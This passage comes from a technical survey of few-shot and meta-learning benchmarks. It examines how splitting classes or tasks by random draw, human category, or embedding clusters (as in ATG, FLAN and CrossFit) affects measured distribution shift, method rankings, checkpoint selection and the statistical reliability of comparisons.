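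$$V_f(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_1) + \mathrm{Var}_f(Q_2)}{2\,\|\mu_f(Q_1) - \mu_f(Q_2)\|^2},$$

where $\mu_f$ is the mean of a class's representations and $\mathrm{Var}_f$ their mean squared distance from it. Two classes with a variance of 1 whose means lie 5 apart score 0.04. During training, this ratio falls towards zero on the training classes, which researchers call neural collapse. Galanti and colleagues argue that with many training classes and many images of each, the ratio should be small for new classes too, so a few labelled images are enough to locate each new class. The experiments in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) fit this: more training classes gave stronger collapse on new classes and better few-shot accuracy.

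Whether miniImageNet has a shifted test therefore depends on what counts as a draw. If classes are the draws, lower accuracy on new classes is a sign of overfitting to a sample of 64 classes, not of distribution shift. This description seems more natural for a model meant to learn new kinds of objects, and Setlur and colleagues treat test classes as random draws from a larger set when they study how reliable comparisons are. Their task-level definition fits better where the same classes recur for every new user, as in handwriting. Even with classes as the draws, the test is still shifted in FC100 and tieredImageNet, whose designers separated the classes by meaning, and it would also be shifted if it were made of one cluster.

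### Tests that match the training tasks

Setlur and colleagues also built tests in which the task distributions do match. One uses FEMNIST, a handwriting collection in which each writer is a task, as in the digit example above. They split the writers randomly into 2,509 for training, 538 for validation and 538 for testing. Each support set has one example of every character.

Another uses Zappos, a collection of 50,025 shoe pictures labelled with attributes such as "high heel" or "suede". Each task represents a shopper who likes shoes with two given attributes, and the model has to tell those shoes from the rest. Setlur and colleagues drew the pairs for training and test tasks from the same 36 attributes. In the version with 50 training tasks, the 25,000 test tasks included 269 pairs that never occurred in training. The test is still in-distribution, because both sets of pairs come from the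 same random procedure.

They compared prototypical networks, FOMAML and two versions of MetaOptNet. MetaOptNet also maps images to points, but separates the classes by fitting a ridge regression or a support vector machine (SVM) to the support set. The table shows accuracy in per cent. FEMNIST has one example per class in the support set, and the other datasets have five.

| Method | FEMNIST, matched | Zappos, matched, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, matched, 50 training tasks | Zappos, shifted | miniImageNet, new classes |
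|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.72 | 86.58 | 77.67 | 74.67 | 76.22 |
| Ridge regression | 94.71 | 85.56 | 74.75 | 73.50 | 77.20 |
| SVM | 94.22 | 85.12 | 74.06 | 72.84 | 77.72 |
| FOMAML | – | 80.14 | 69.85 | 68.12 | 75.96 |

On Zappos with 50 training tasks, prototypical networks beat the SVM method, 77.67% to 74.06%. On miniImageNet, the SVM method won, 77.72% to 76.22%. That 1.5-point gap matters because new methods in this field often claim improvements no larger than that. FEMNIST adds little to the comparison because its gaps are about as large as the margins of error.

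But Zappos and miniImageNet differ in more than shift. Zappos contains only shoes, and its tasks have two classes instead of five. The shifted version of Zappos, an early example of a split made by clustering, helps separate the effect of shift from these other differences. Setlur and colleagues drew a graph with a node for each of 66 attributes and weighted each link by the number of shoes that had both attributes. They then used spectral clustering, which looks for a cut through weak links, to divide the graph into the 36 attributes used for training and 30 others for testing. The methods ranked in the same order on this shifted test as on the matched one, so shift alone can't explain why the order reversed on miniImageNet.

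The better evidence comes from testing the same trained models on both the training classes and new ones. Setlur and colleagues built matched test tasks from images of the training classes that were not used in training. For miniImageNet, they found about 700 such images in ImageNet for each of the 64 training classes. For tieredImageNet, FC100 and CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, they held back about a fifth of the images of each training class. On the matched tests of all four benchmarks, the methods ranked as they had on Zappos, but on new classes the order changed. Two methods that first train an ordinary classifier beat every meta-learning method on new classes but lost to the best meta-learning method on the training classes.

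They also varied the mismatch gradually. Each class in a test task came from the new classes with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise from the training classes. Accuracy never rose as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 1. On miniImageNet, the methods mostly kept their $\lambda = 0$ ranking up to about $\lambda = 0.2$, an average of one new class per 5-way task. In most cases, two methods swapped places at most once. Because the training data and models stayed the same, this experiment ties the reversal to the test classes much more directly than comparing shoes with ImageNet photographs does.

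The matched tests on training classes reward recognition as well as adaptation. A model that has trained on 64 classes may already tell them apart, and may need the support set only to identify which five are in the task and how they are numbered. A method could therefore do well on these tests without being good at learning new classes. Some training choices also raised accuracy on new classes but lowered it on the training classes, such as training prototypical networks on 20-way tasks or always using the same support images for a class.

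### A benchmark that reports nearer and farther tests

*Meta Omnium* (Bohdal, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports two kinds of test for several types of vision problem. Its "in-distribution" tests use new classes from datasets seen in training, and its out-of-distribution tests use new datasets. Both are shifted under the task-level definition, so the comparison is between a smaller shift and a larger one.

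The table gives some of their results for models trained on one type of problem at a time. Meta-Curvature is a variant of MAML that also learns how to rescale its gradient steps. The keypoint score is the percentage of body joints that the model places close enough to the correct position.

| Method | Classification, seen datasets | Classification, new datasets | Keypoints, seen dataset | Keypoints, new dataset |
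|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 70.4 | 59.4 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Meta-Curvature | 64.8 | 61.4 | 43.5 | 16.0 |
| MAML | 58.7 | 61.6 | 25.4 | 33.0 |
| Training from scratch | 31.5 | 42.0 | 21.0 | 26.0 |

The ranking also reversed in classification, where prototypical networks led on the seen datasets but fell behind MAML and Meta-Curvature on the new ones. MAML even scored higher on the new datasets than on the seen ones, apparently because the new datasets are easier. A network trained from scratch on the support set (bottom row) has no meta-training to transfer, so its score depends only on how hard the tasks are, and it scored 10.5 points higher on the new datasets. The 11-point drop for prototypical networks therefore probably understates how much the shift lowered their score.

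On keypoints, Meta-Curvature ranked first of nine methods on the seen-dataset test but last on the new-dataset test, below training from scratch. The seen-dataset test contains only cows and the new-dataset test only humans, so this change could easily be specific to those two species. In segmentation, prototypical networks came first on both tests.

### Choosing a checkpoint with the wrong validation tasks

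Experimenters save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during meta-training and usually test the one with the highest accuracy on the validation tasks. If the validation tasks use a third set of classes, they come from a third distribution, so that checkpoint may not be the best one for the test tasks.

On FC100, Setlur and colleagues compared the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy to the one that did best on the test tasks. The first scored lower on the test tasks by 1.1 points for the SVM method, 1.2 for ridge regression, 0.7 for prototypical networks and 0.9 for FOMAML. The best checkpoints of different methods were often less than 1.5 points apart, so an unlucky choice of checkpoint could change the ranking of the methods.

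Some of this loss would remain even with matched validation tasks, because the highest of many noisy test scores is partly luck. But noise doesn't explain all of the loss. When prototypical networks were trained on miniImageNet, validation accuracy generally held steady or rose, while test accuracy began to fall after epoch 30 (an epoch is a fixed stretch of training). After that epoch, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy was about −0.12. On the matched version of Zappos, validation and test accuracy agreed better than on any of the shifted benchmarks.

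The alternative is to choose the checkpoint that does best on fresh examples of the training classes. For prototypical networks on tieredImageNet, this gave 80.45% on the test tasks, matching the best checkpoint, whereas selecting on the validation classes gave 80.05%. For the SVM method on CIFAR-FS, it gave only 80.49%, against 82.65% with the validation classes. Neither rule is safe in general. Bohdal and colleagues select on validation tasks from both seen and new datasets, which seems a sensible compromise, although for keypoints it means using computer-generated horses and tigers as a proxy for humans.

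The same problem arises if the test tasks form one cluster. Validation tasks from the training clusters resemble the training tasks too closely, and those from another cluster may differ from the training tasks in a different way than the test tasks do. Using tasks from the test cluster would reveal the test distribution. Setlur and colleagues suggest cross-validation over the training classes as one way to choose a model's settings, and the same method can be applied to clusters. The experimenter leaves out each training cluster in turn and picks the settings that perform best on average on the left-out clusters. This at least favours settings that work on an unfamiliar cluster, but it requires one training run per cluster for every combination of settings tested, and each run still needs a rule for choosing its checkpoint.

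### Twenty test classes are a small sample

A test on 20 classes can also rank two methods wrongly by chance. Setlur and colleagues tested a prototypical network and a ridge regression model, both trained on miniImageNet, on 120 other ImageNet classes. One model was better by 0.5 points over all 120. They then drew 100 random sets of 20 classes and compared the models on each. The worse model came out ahead in 15% of the draws, and 25% of the draws overstated the better model's lead by more than 0.5 points.

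To try a larger number of test classes, they used models trained on 64 classes of tieredImageNet and drew the test classes from a pool of 552 others. The true gap was again 0.5 points. With 20 test classes the order flipped in 20% of the draws, and with 160 it never flipped in 100 draws. This is about what sampling theory predicts, since a flip rate of 20% implies that the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With 160 of the 552 classes, the standard deviation shrinks to just under 0.2, and a gap of 0.5 should then flip in roughly 0.3% of draws. Training on 351 classes instead of 64 lowered the flip rate on 20 test classes to 9%.

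More test tasks wouldn't have solved the problem. Each draw already used 20,000 tasks, so almost all of the remaining variation came from the choice of classes. The usual confidence intervals miss this variation because they treat the tasks as independent, even when they reuse the same images. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how much image reuse alone can matter. Its standard test has 600 tasks with 100 images each, which requires 60,000 images. One of its datasets, a collection of textures, has only 840 test images, so each appears about 71 times. For one model, the usual method gave an accuracy of 79.59% ± 0.52. When no image could appear twice, the result was 84.00% ± 4.50. Even that margin may be too small, because different tasks can still share classes.

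Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing two methods on the same tasks and analysing the difference in accuracy on each task. On a traffic-sign dataset, the accuracies of two methods correlated at 0.675 across tasks. If the two accuracies vary equally, pairing them shrinks the margin of error for their difference by about 43%. In one comparison on this dataset, the usual intervals favoured one method and the paired test favoured the other. But pairing only removes variation that the two methods share. If one method suits the 20 test classes better, the paired test will show a real difference that may not hold for other classes.

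A test split made of one cluster makes this problem worse, because its tasks resemble one another. Suppose the gap between two methods varies across clusters with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and across tasks within a cluster with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The average gap over $m$ tasks from one randomly chosen cluster then has variance

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}.$$

Adding tasks to the cluster doesn't shrink the first term. If $\sigma_b$ is 1 point and $\sigma_w$ is 2 points, 50 tasks give a standard deviation of 1.04 points, and 500 tasks only reduce it to 1.00. Spreading the 50 tasks evenly over four clusters would reduce it to 0.57. A single held-out cluster can show which method does better on that cluster, but an experimenter has to hold out several, together or one after another, to find out which method copes better with new clusters in general.

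## Image benchmarks split by clustering class embeddings

FC100 and tieredImageNet assign whole categories of classes, defined by people, to training or test, so fewer test classes closely resemble training classes than in miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, which split classes at random. FC100 and CIFAR-FS both use the photographs in CIFAR100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 categories of five, such as trees or large carnivores. FC100 uses 12 categories for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. tieredImageNet similarly splits categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and has 351 training classes and 160 test classes.

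Splitting by category can lower accuracy substantially. Arnold and Sha (2021), in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, trained MAML with the same small network on both versions of CIFAR100. With five examples per class, it scored 72.99% on CIFAR-FS and 51.48% on FC100. The drop was much smaller on tieredImageNet, where prototypical networks scored 85.46% on a random split of the classes and 80.02% on the original split.

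FC100's test tasks are also inherently harder because its 20 test classes come from only 4 categories. Of the 190 possible pairs of classes, 40 share a category, compared with about 8 in a random split, and any five classes include at least two from the same category. In tieredImageNet, each task takes five of 160 classes, so closely related classes rarely appear in the same task. *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality* (Bennequin, 2022) found that tieredImageNet's tasks are strongly biased towards very dissimilar classes. This may explain the smaller drop on tieredImageNet, although the two benchmarks also differ in network and in number of training classes.

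Human categories are also limited in practice because someone has to supply them. LFW10, one of the datasets Arnold and Sha used, has photographs of 158 famous people, and faces have no obvious hierarchy. Arnold and Sha's method, automatic taskset generation (ATG), derives the split from the images and class labels alone.

### Two centroids and a target divergence

ATG starts with a network trained on the whole dataset, including the classes that will later be held out. It averages the network's representations of all images of class $i$ into a class embedding $\phi_i$ and rescales it to length 1. It then places two points among the embeddings, a training centroid $\mu_{train}$ and a test centroid $\mu_{test}$. Each centroid defines a probability distribution over the $M$ classes:

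$$p_{train}(y_i) = \frac{\exp(-\|\phi_i - \mu_{train}\|^2)}{\sum_{j} \exp(-\|\phi_j - \mu_{train}\|^2)},$$

and likewise for $p_{test}$. This is a softmax of the negative squared distance, so nearer classes get higher probabilities.

Arnold and Sha print the formula without the minus sign, which would make the farthest class the most probable. This is probably a misprint, because they compare the method to soft K-means, which groups points with the nearest centre, and their formula for prototypical networks has the minus sign. The omission is harmless. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is $1 + \|\mu\|^2 - 2\phi_i \cdot \mu$, and only the last term differs between classes, so the rest cancels in the softmax. Flipping the sign therefore has the same effect as replacing $\mu$ with $-\mu$, and the optimiser can select either point.

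ATG moves the two centroids by gradient descent to minimise

$$J = -\sum_{i} \log \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{train}(y_i) + p_{test}(y_i)\big) + \lambda\,\big(D(p_{train} \,\|\, p_{test}) - R\big)^2.$$

The sum penalises leaving a class out, because a class with a low probability under both centroids adds a large amount to it. It is smallest when the two probabilities average $1/M$ for every class. In the second term, $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $R$ is the distance the experimenter wants. This penalty grows as $D$ moves away from $R$ in either direction, so it pushes the centroids apart if $D$ is below $R$ and pulls them together if $D$ is above $R$. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments.

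Arnold and Sha mostly used a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for $D$. The ordinary KL divergence, $\sum_i p(y_i) \log \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$, is zero if $p$ and $q$ are equal and grows as they favour different classes. Its value depends on the order of $p$ and $q$, so the symmetrised version combines both orders.

Suppose there are four classes, with training probabilities of 0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09 and test probabilities in the reverse order. Each class's training and test probabilities average 0.25, so the first term is at its minimum. The KL divergence is 0.97 in either direction, which almost matches a target of 0.96. For a target of 0.04, the centroids would have to move until the probabilities of 0.41 and 0.09 became about 0.285 and 0.215.

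To turn the probabilities into a split, ATG ranks the classes by the ratio $p_{train}/p_{test}$ and assigns the top 60% to training. It assigns the rest alternately to test and validation, starting with the lowest-ranked class, which goes to test. Assigning each class to its more probable set instead sometimes left only three test classes, too few for a 5-way task.

The fixed share of 60% weakens $R$'s control over the split. The logarithm of the ratio equals $2\phi_i \cdot (\mu_{train} - \mu_{test})$ plus a constant, so the ranking depends only on the direction of the line between the centroids. Moving the centroids farther apart along the same line changes $D$ but not the split. In the four-class example, the first two classes rank highest for both targets. The effect also appears in Arnold and Sha's published class lists, where the splits for $R = 0.32$ and $R = 0.96$ share 36 of their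 40 held-out classes on miniImageNet and 28 of 40 on CIFAR100.

### How accuracy changed with the split

Arnold and Sha generated splits with increasing divergence for CIFAR100, miniImageNet, tieredImageNet, LFW10 and EMNIST, a set of 62 handwritten characters. On each split they tested a method they call Multiclass, which trains an ordinary classifier on the training classes, removes its last layer and classifies the test images by the nearest prototype. On all five datasets, test accuracy fell as the divergence rose, and validation accuracy closely followed test accuracy.

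They also compared several methods on random splits, "easy" splits ($R = 0.04$) and "hard" splits ($R = 0.96$). ANIL is a variant of MAML that takes less compute because it updates only the last layer during adaptation. The table shows five-shot accuracy in per cent. MAML was not trained on tieredImageNet because it would have taken too much compute.

| Split | MAML | ANIL | Prototypical networks | Multiclass |
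|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, random | 73.16 | 69.81 | 71.12 | 69.24 |
| CIFAR100, easy | 65.19 | 59.43 | 63.66 | 63.97 |
| CIFAR100, hard | 55.73 | 49.27 | 50.46 | 53.02 |
| CIFAR100, by category (FC100) | 51.48 | 50.12 | 51.16 | 51.22 |
| miniImageNet, random | 72.25 | 62.77 | 69.70 | 72.03 |
| miniImageNet, easy | 67.92 | 61.98 | 66.64 | 70.27 |
| miniImageNet, hard | 62.25 | 54.42 | 60.36 | 61.86 |
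| tieredImageNet, random | – | 80.60 | 85.46 | 86.98 |
| tieredImageNet, easy | – | 76.57 | 84.33 | 85.50 |
| tieredImageNet, hard | – | 73.24 | 78.64 | 81.90 |
| tieredImageNet, by category | – | 74.81 | 80.02 | 82.53 |

ATG's hard splits are about as difficult as the splits by category. On CIFAR100, MAML and Multiclass did worse on FC100, which is split by category, and the other two methods did slightly worse on ATG's hard split. On tieredImageNet, all three methods scored 0.6 to 1.6 points lower on the hard split than on the original.

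ATG's groupings differ from human categories. Arnold and Sha used Ward clustering to build a tree of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from each of three networks' class embeddings. To compare two trees, they counted the steps between every pair of classes in each tree, normalised the counts and averaged the differences. The three trees differed from one another by 1.99 to 2.26 and from WordNet by 8.35 to 8.60. Traffic lights and theatres were only three steps apart, apparently because both contain many red pixels. Orangutans and macaques, whose fur differs in colour and texture, were nine steps apart.

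Some of that fourfold difference may come from the shape of the trees. Ward clustering always joins two groups at a time, while a WordNet category can have many branches or just one, and some parts of WordNet form loops. Two trees could therefore group the classes the same way and still differ in the number of steps between two classes. A tree clustered from WordNet's own distances would have made a fairer comparison.

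### Hard to transfer to, or just hard

Lower accuracy on a hard split does not necessarily mean that less knowledge transferred. Test classes in a tight cluster are far from the training classes, but they are also close to one another, so any model would struggle to tell them apart. In motivating ATG, Arnold and Sha likewise expect a test set to be harder the farther it is from the training classes and the more tightly its own classes cluster.

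In the CIFAR100 splits, the easy test set has no mammals, and its tasks involve telling apart classes such as clouds, beetles, sunflowers and mushrooms. The hard test set has eight mammal classes, including lion, tiger, wolf and fox, in photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR100's own categories would not show this difference, since 20 pairs of classes share a category in the easy test set and 17 in the hard one. Foxes and wolves, for example, look alike but belong to different categories.

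Tasks can be made harder without moving any class between training and test. *How to distribute data across tasks for meta-learning?* (2021) keeps the standard split of CIFAR-FS and makes hard tasks by drawing all their classes from one high-level category. *Exploring intra-task relations to improve meta-learning algorithms* (2023) divides 150 classes into 15 clusters and defines a hard task as one whose classes all come from the same cluster. A test split made from one of ATG's clusters would contain many such tasks, whatever the model had trained on.

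How well the measured distance predicts accuracy also depends on the choice of divergence. Arnold and Sha took a network trained on ImageNet and made 100 five-way tasks from each of four collections: birds, fungi, flowers and planes. For several measures, they correlated each task's distance from the ImageNet classes with the accuracy on that task. The symmetrised KL divergence did best, with correlations of −0.73 on birds, −0.49 on fungi and −0.43 on both flowers and planes. The Euclidean distance between the centroids reached −0.50 on birds, −0.17 on fungi, −0.33 on flowers and −0.08 on planes.

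The KL divergence in this experiment compared two Gaussian distributions, so it depends on how tightly a task's classes cluster as well as on their mean. Suppose that, along a single direction, the ImageNet classes have a standard deviation of 1 and a task's classes have the same mean. If the task's classes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the symmetrised divergence (averaged over both orders) is 0.56. At 0.25 it rises to 3.5, although the Euclidean distance between the means is zero in both cases. On planes, the distance between centroids accounts for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy and the KL divergence for 18%, so the KL divergence may predict accuracy there mostly because it reflects how hard the classes are to separate.

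Arnold and Sha warn that the correlations are fairly low and that their method is poorly suited to measuring the difficulty of individual tasks. Even the strongest correlation, on birds, leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained.

### Own-task accuracy on the test classes

Own-task accuracy can correct for this, as in the four-task example above. Here it is the few-shot accuracy of a second network trained on other images of the test classes. MAML's accuracy on CIFAR100 falls by about 17 points from the random split to the hard one. If the second network's accuracy fell by 13 points between the same two tests, from 85% to 72%, only about 4 of MAML's 17 points would reflect worse transfer. Arnold and Sha's comparison has no such control, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop is due to worse transfer.

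Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, took a similar approach with whole datasets, measuring two properties of each of eight image collections. *Domain similarity* compares the collection with the source data, such as ImageNet, and is based on the earth mover's distance. Each dataset is represented by its class averages, weighted by their numbers of images, and the distance is the least total work needed to shift the weight from one set of averages to the other. To measure *few-shot difficulty*, which does not depend on the source data, they trained a network on a labelled 20% of the collection, tested it on 5-way tasks from the rest, and converted the accuracy $a$ (in per cent) into a difficulty of $\exp(-0.01a)$. An accuracy of 90% gives a difficulty of 0.41, and one of 30% gives 0.74.

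The table lists the collections from most to least similar to ImageNet. The last column gives the five-shot accuracy of an ImageNet network with a new classifier fitted to each support set.

| Collection | Difficulty rank (1 = hardest) | Accuracy with ImageNet network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 6 | 79.22 |
| CUB (birds) | 3 | 83.93 |
| Cars | 4 | 66.38 |
| Plantae (plants) | 5 | 63.21 |
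| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 84.73 |
| CropDisease (diseased plants) | 8 | 92.81 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 2 | 44.10 |
| ChestX (chest X-rays) | 1 | 25.51 |

Similarity to ImageNet predicts these accuracies poorly. Its rank correlation with accuracy is 0.38, compared with −0.83 for difficulty. Both figures are rough because there are only eight collections, and difficulty has an advantage because it comes from the same kind of task on the same images. Still, the diseased plants are less similar to ImageNet than five of the other collections, yet the ImageNet network was most accurate on them because the diseases are easy to tell apart.

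Another experiment by Oh and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the transfer loss itself. It compared a network trained on miniImageNet's labelled images with networks of the same size trained on unlabelled images from the target collection. These networks used self-supervised learning, which in one common form teaches a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly. On satellite images, the miniImageNet network reached 84.00% accuracy and the best self-supervised one reached 92.36%, although it had seen only 5,400 images. Training on miniImageNet instead of satellite images therefore lost at least 8 points. On chest X-rays, the most distant collection, the figures were 27.01% and 27.83%, where guessing would give 20%. Training on X-rays hardly helped, so the low accuracy there is weak evidence of shift.

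Few-shot difficulty is an imperfect control because the size of the labelled 20% varies so much, with about 12 images per class for the birds and about 740 for the X-rays. The birds may rank third hardest partly because they have so few labelled images. Although the scenes rank as easier, the ImageNet network did better on the birds, presumably because ImageNet has dozens of bird classes. The control would be more reliable for a split within one dataset, where classes have similar numbers of images.

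The opposite approach is to fix the test classes and change the training classes, as *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification* (2020) did with miniImageNet. Training on miniImageNet's own 64 training classes gave 78.95% accuracy, and training on 64 random classes from a much larger pool, with 600 images each, gave 75.48%. Since the test was the same, its difficulty can't explain the 3.5-point gap. The paper attributes the gap to a closer relationship between the benchmark's training and test classes. Running this comparison on ATG's hard test classes, with nearby and distant training classes, would directly measure how much the shift lowers accuracy.

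Such an experiment would also need a definition of nearness. *Learning to Select Base Classes for Few-shot Classification* (2020) describes a similarity ratio, which divides a new class's average similarity to its few closest training classes by its average similarity to all of them. Earlier work found that few-shot accuracy rises with this ratio. A test class far from ATG's training centroid can still be very similar to two or three training classes, and this finding suggests that those classes affect accuracy.

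### Distances between single tasks

ATG gives one number for a whole split, whereas *Probabilistic task modelling for meta-learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2021) measures the distance of each test task from the training tasks. It adapts a method for finding topics in text, treating a task as a document and its images as words. The model learns eight "themes", each a Gaussian distribution in a space of image representations, and describes each task as a mixture of these themes. The distance from a new task to a training task is the KL divergence between their inferred distributions over mixtures. Unlike a cross-task accuracy matrix, this method doesn't need a separate classifier for each task.

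They trained MAML on miniImageNet and on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and tested it on 100 tasks from each with one example per class. They then averaged each test task's distances to 10,000 training tasks. On both datasets, accuracy fell as this average rose. Accuracy also fell as the entropy of a task's theme mixture rose, and they treat high entropy as a sign of a difficult task. Because they analyzed distance and entropy separately, the results don't show whether distance would still predict accuracy among tasks of equal entropy.

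Tasks from the same split vary in difficulty. miniImageNet's 20 test classes allow 15,504 different five-way tasks, ignoring class order, and MAML's accuracy on them ranged from 20% to 70%. Labeling the whole split "easy" or "hard" hides this variation.

An earlier version of the work, *Similarity of Classification Tasks* (2021), gives better evidence that distance matters for transfer. Nguyen and colleagues trained several meta-learning methods on the 1,000 training tasks closest to the miniImageNet test tasks, then tested them on all 15,504 test tasks. Accuracy was higher than after training on 1,000 random tasks, and test difficulty can't explain the gain because the test tasks were the same in both cases. However, selecting the training tasks required five labelled images per class from the test tasks, which a real benchmark wouldn't allow during training.

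The same work plots accuracy against distance for five methods, including MAML and prototypical networks. Accuracy fell with distance for all five, but more steeply for some. Each plotted point averages many tasks at similar distances, so the trend looks smoother than it would for single tasks. The more recent *Task Attribute Distance for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) also uses a distance between tasks to estimate how hard it will be to adapt to a new one. It compares classes by the distributions of their attributes, then combines these comparisons into a distance between tasks.

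### Which methods did best on hard splits

Arnold and Sha built ATG to test the claim, popular by 2021, that a good fixed representation is enough for few-shot learning and that updating the whole network on the support set adds little. They expected the claim to fail when training and test classes differ enough. On the hard splits, they also tested Finetune, which updates the whole Multiclass network with five gradient steps on each test task. The table shows five-shot accuracy in per cent.

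| Hard split | Prototypical networks | Multiclass | MAML | Finetune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 50.46 | 53.02 | 55.73 | 70.98 |
| miniImageNet | 60.36 | 61.86 | 62.25 | 70.47 |
| tieredImageNet | 78.64 | 81.90 | – | 83.57 |
| LFW10 | 85.48 | 82.26 | 86.36 | 83.35 |
| EMNIST | 89.81 | 90.96 | 91.92 | 93.51 |

On all five datasets, a method that updates the whole network performed best. Finetune scored lower than prototypical networks on the face dataset, but its 18-point lead over Multiclass on CIFAR100 is far too large to be luck. However, Arnold and Sha report Finetune only on the hard splits. If it has the same lead on random splits, which it might, the lead has nothing to do with shift.

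MAML was also tested on the easier splits, and its results don't show a clear reversal. On the random splits, it already beat prototypical networks by 2.0 points on CIFAR100 and 2.6 points on miniImageNet. On the hard splits, its lead grew to 5.3 points on CIFAR100 but shrank to 1.9 points on miniImageNet. On FC100, where MAML's accuracy was lower still, its lead was only 0.3 points.

Arnold and Sha also fitted a line to each method's accuracy as a function of the divergence. MAML had the shallowest slope on all four datasets where they trained it. Along the fitted lines, accuracy falls by 10.6 points for MAML and 13.7 for prototypical networks between the easy and hard splits of CIFAR100. On miniImageNet it falls by 6.1 and 6.6 points, and choosing a different 20 test classes could easily reverse that 0.5-point difference.

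Other comparisons support parts of the result. Moving to new datasets also favoured MAML over prototypical networks in Bohdal and colleagues' classification tests, but not in their segmentation tests. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning beat meta-learning methods such as MAML when the source and target data differed widely. That finding fits Finetune's results better than it fits the case for MAML.

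Difficulty alone can also change which method performs best. *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) sorted the test tasks of standard benchmarks by difficulty, without changing the training or test classes. On tieredImageNet, prototypical networks did best on the easy tasks, while a method that fits a ridge regression to the support set did slightly better on the hard ones. If methods rank differently on an easy and a hard split, this is therefore weak evidence about transfer unless own-task accuracy shows that the test classes in both splits are equally hard to tell apart.

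## Language benchmarks that hold out clusters of tasks

An image benchmark can guarantee that no test class occurs in training, but language benchmarks have no equally simple rule, because two datasets with different names may need the same skill. For example, SQuAD requires a model to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and QNLI requires it to decide whether a given sentence contains the answer to a question. Researchers usually classify SQuAD as question answering and QNLI as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. But QNLI's examples were converted from SQuAD's questions, so a model trained on SQuAD has already practised much of what QNLI requires.

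Holding out whole groups of related tasks should reduce this problem, but it requires deciding which tasks are related. Researchers have grouped tasks by human-defined categories, by the wording of task descriptions, and by measured transfer between tasks.

### Human categories in FLAN

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. They rewrote the datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter language model on them to produce FLAN. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate version of FLAN on the other clusters. In the main tests, FLAN received an instruction but no support set.

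A dataset counted as unseen only if the training data included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. Wei and colleagues also left the paraphrase datasets out of training when they tested NLI, and left the NLI datasets out when they tested paraphrase. This makes sense, since two sentences that mean the same thing follow from each other. But the cluster labels alone didn't show this overlap, so excluding both clusters required judgement, and they acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

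With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This is good evidence that training on instructions helps with other types of task, but it doesn't show that the held-out clusters were far from the training clusters. Wei and colleagues didn't compare their split with a random one or with measured transfer between clusters. The closest they came was an experiment that tested on three fixed clusters and added seven training clusters one at a time. Average performance rose with every addition except sentiment analysis. They added the clusters in only one order, so the results don't show which cluster helped most.

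They also repeated this test with five model sizes. Fine-tuning on the training clusters raised performance on the held-out clusters for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it for those with 8 billion or fewer. The split was the same for every size, so the categories alone can't determine the shift that matters for a given model.

### Random and category-based partitions in CrossFit

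In *CrossFit*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) compared random and category-based splits. They sorted 160 language tasks into categories by hand and built eight splits. For each split, they trained BART-Base, a model with 139 million parameters, on the training tasks and fine-tuned it on the support set of each test task. A support set had 16 examples per class, or 32 in total for tasks without classes.

The score is the average relative gain over a BART model fine-tuned on the support set alone. If training on other tasks raises performance on one test task from 50 to 70 (a gain of 40%) and lowers it on another from 40 to 30 (a loss of 25%), the average gain is 7.5%. The table shows this gain for multi-task training, which pools the training tasks, and for MAML.

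| Partition | Training tasks | Test tasks | Multi-task gain (%) | MAML gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 120 of all kinds | 20 of all kinds | 35.06 | 28.50 |
| NLI held out | 57 other classification | 8 NLI | 16.94 | 12.30 |
| Paraphrase held out | 61 other classification | 4 paraphrase | 18.21 | 17.90 |
| Reading comprehension held out | 42 other question answering | 9 reading comprehension | 32.81 | 27.28 |
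| Multiple choice held out | 29 other question answering | 22 multiple choice | 12.20 | 4.69 |
| Same format | 45 classification | 10 classification | 11.68 | 9.37 |
| Mixed formats | 23 classification, 22 other | the same 10 | 11.82 | 9.69 |
| Different format | 45 other | the same 10 | 11.91 | 9.33 |

The random partition has the largest gain, but its test tasks differ from those of the other partitions. Ye and colleagues therefore also compared gains on four tasks that appeared both in the random test set and in a held-out category. With multi-task training, holding out the category lowered the gain on QNLI from 15.89% to 10.88%, on QuoRef from 25.47% to 12.25%, and on Race-High from 26.71% to 7.27%. It raised the gain on the AI2 ARC science questions from 1.30% to 6.49%. The average gain over the four tasks fell from 17.3% to 9.2%.

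The amount of training data might explain that fall, but the difficulty of the test tasks can't. The random partition had more varied training tasks than the category-based partitions, and two to four times as many. A fairer comparison would start from the same training set and remove either the tasks related to the test tasks or an equal number of random ones.

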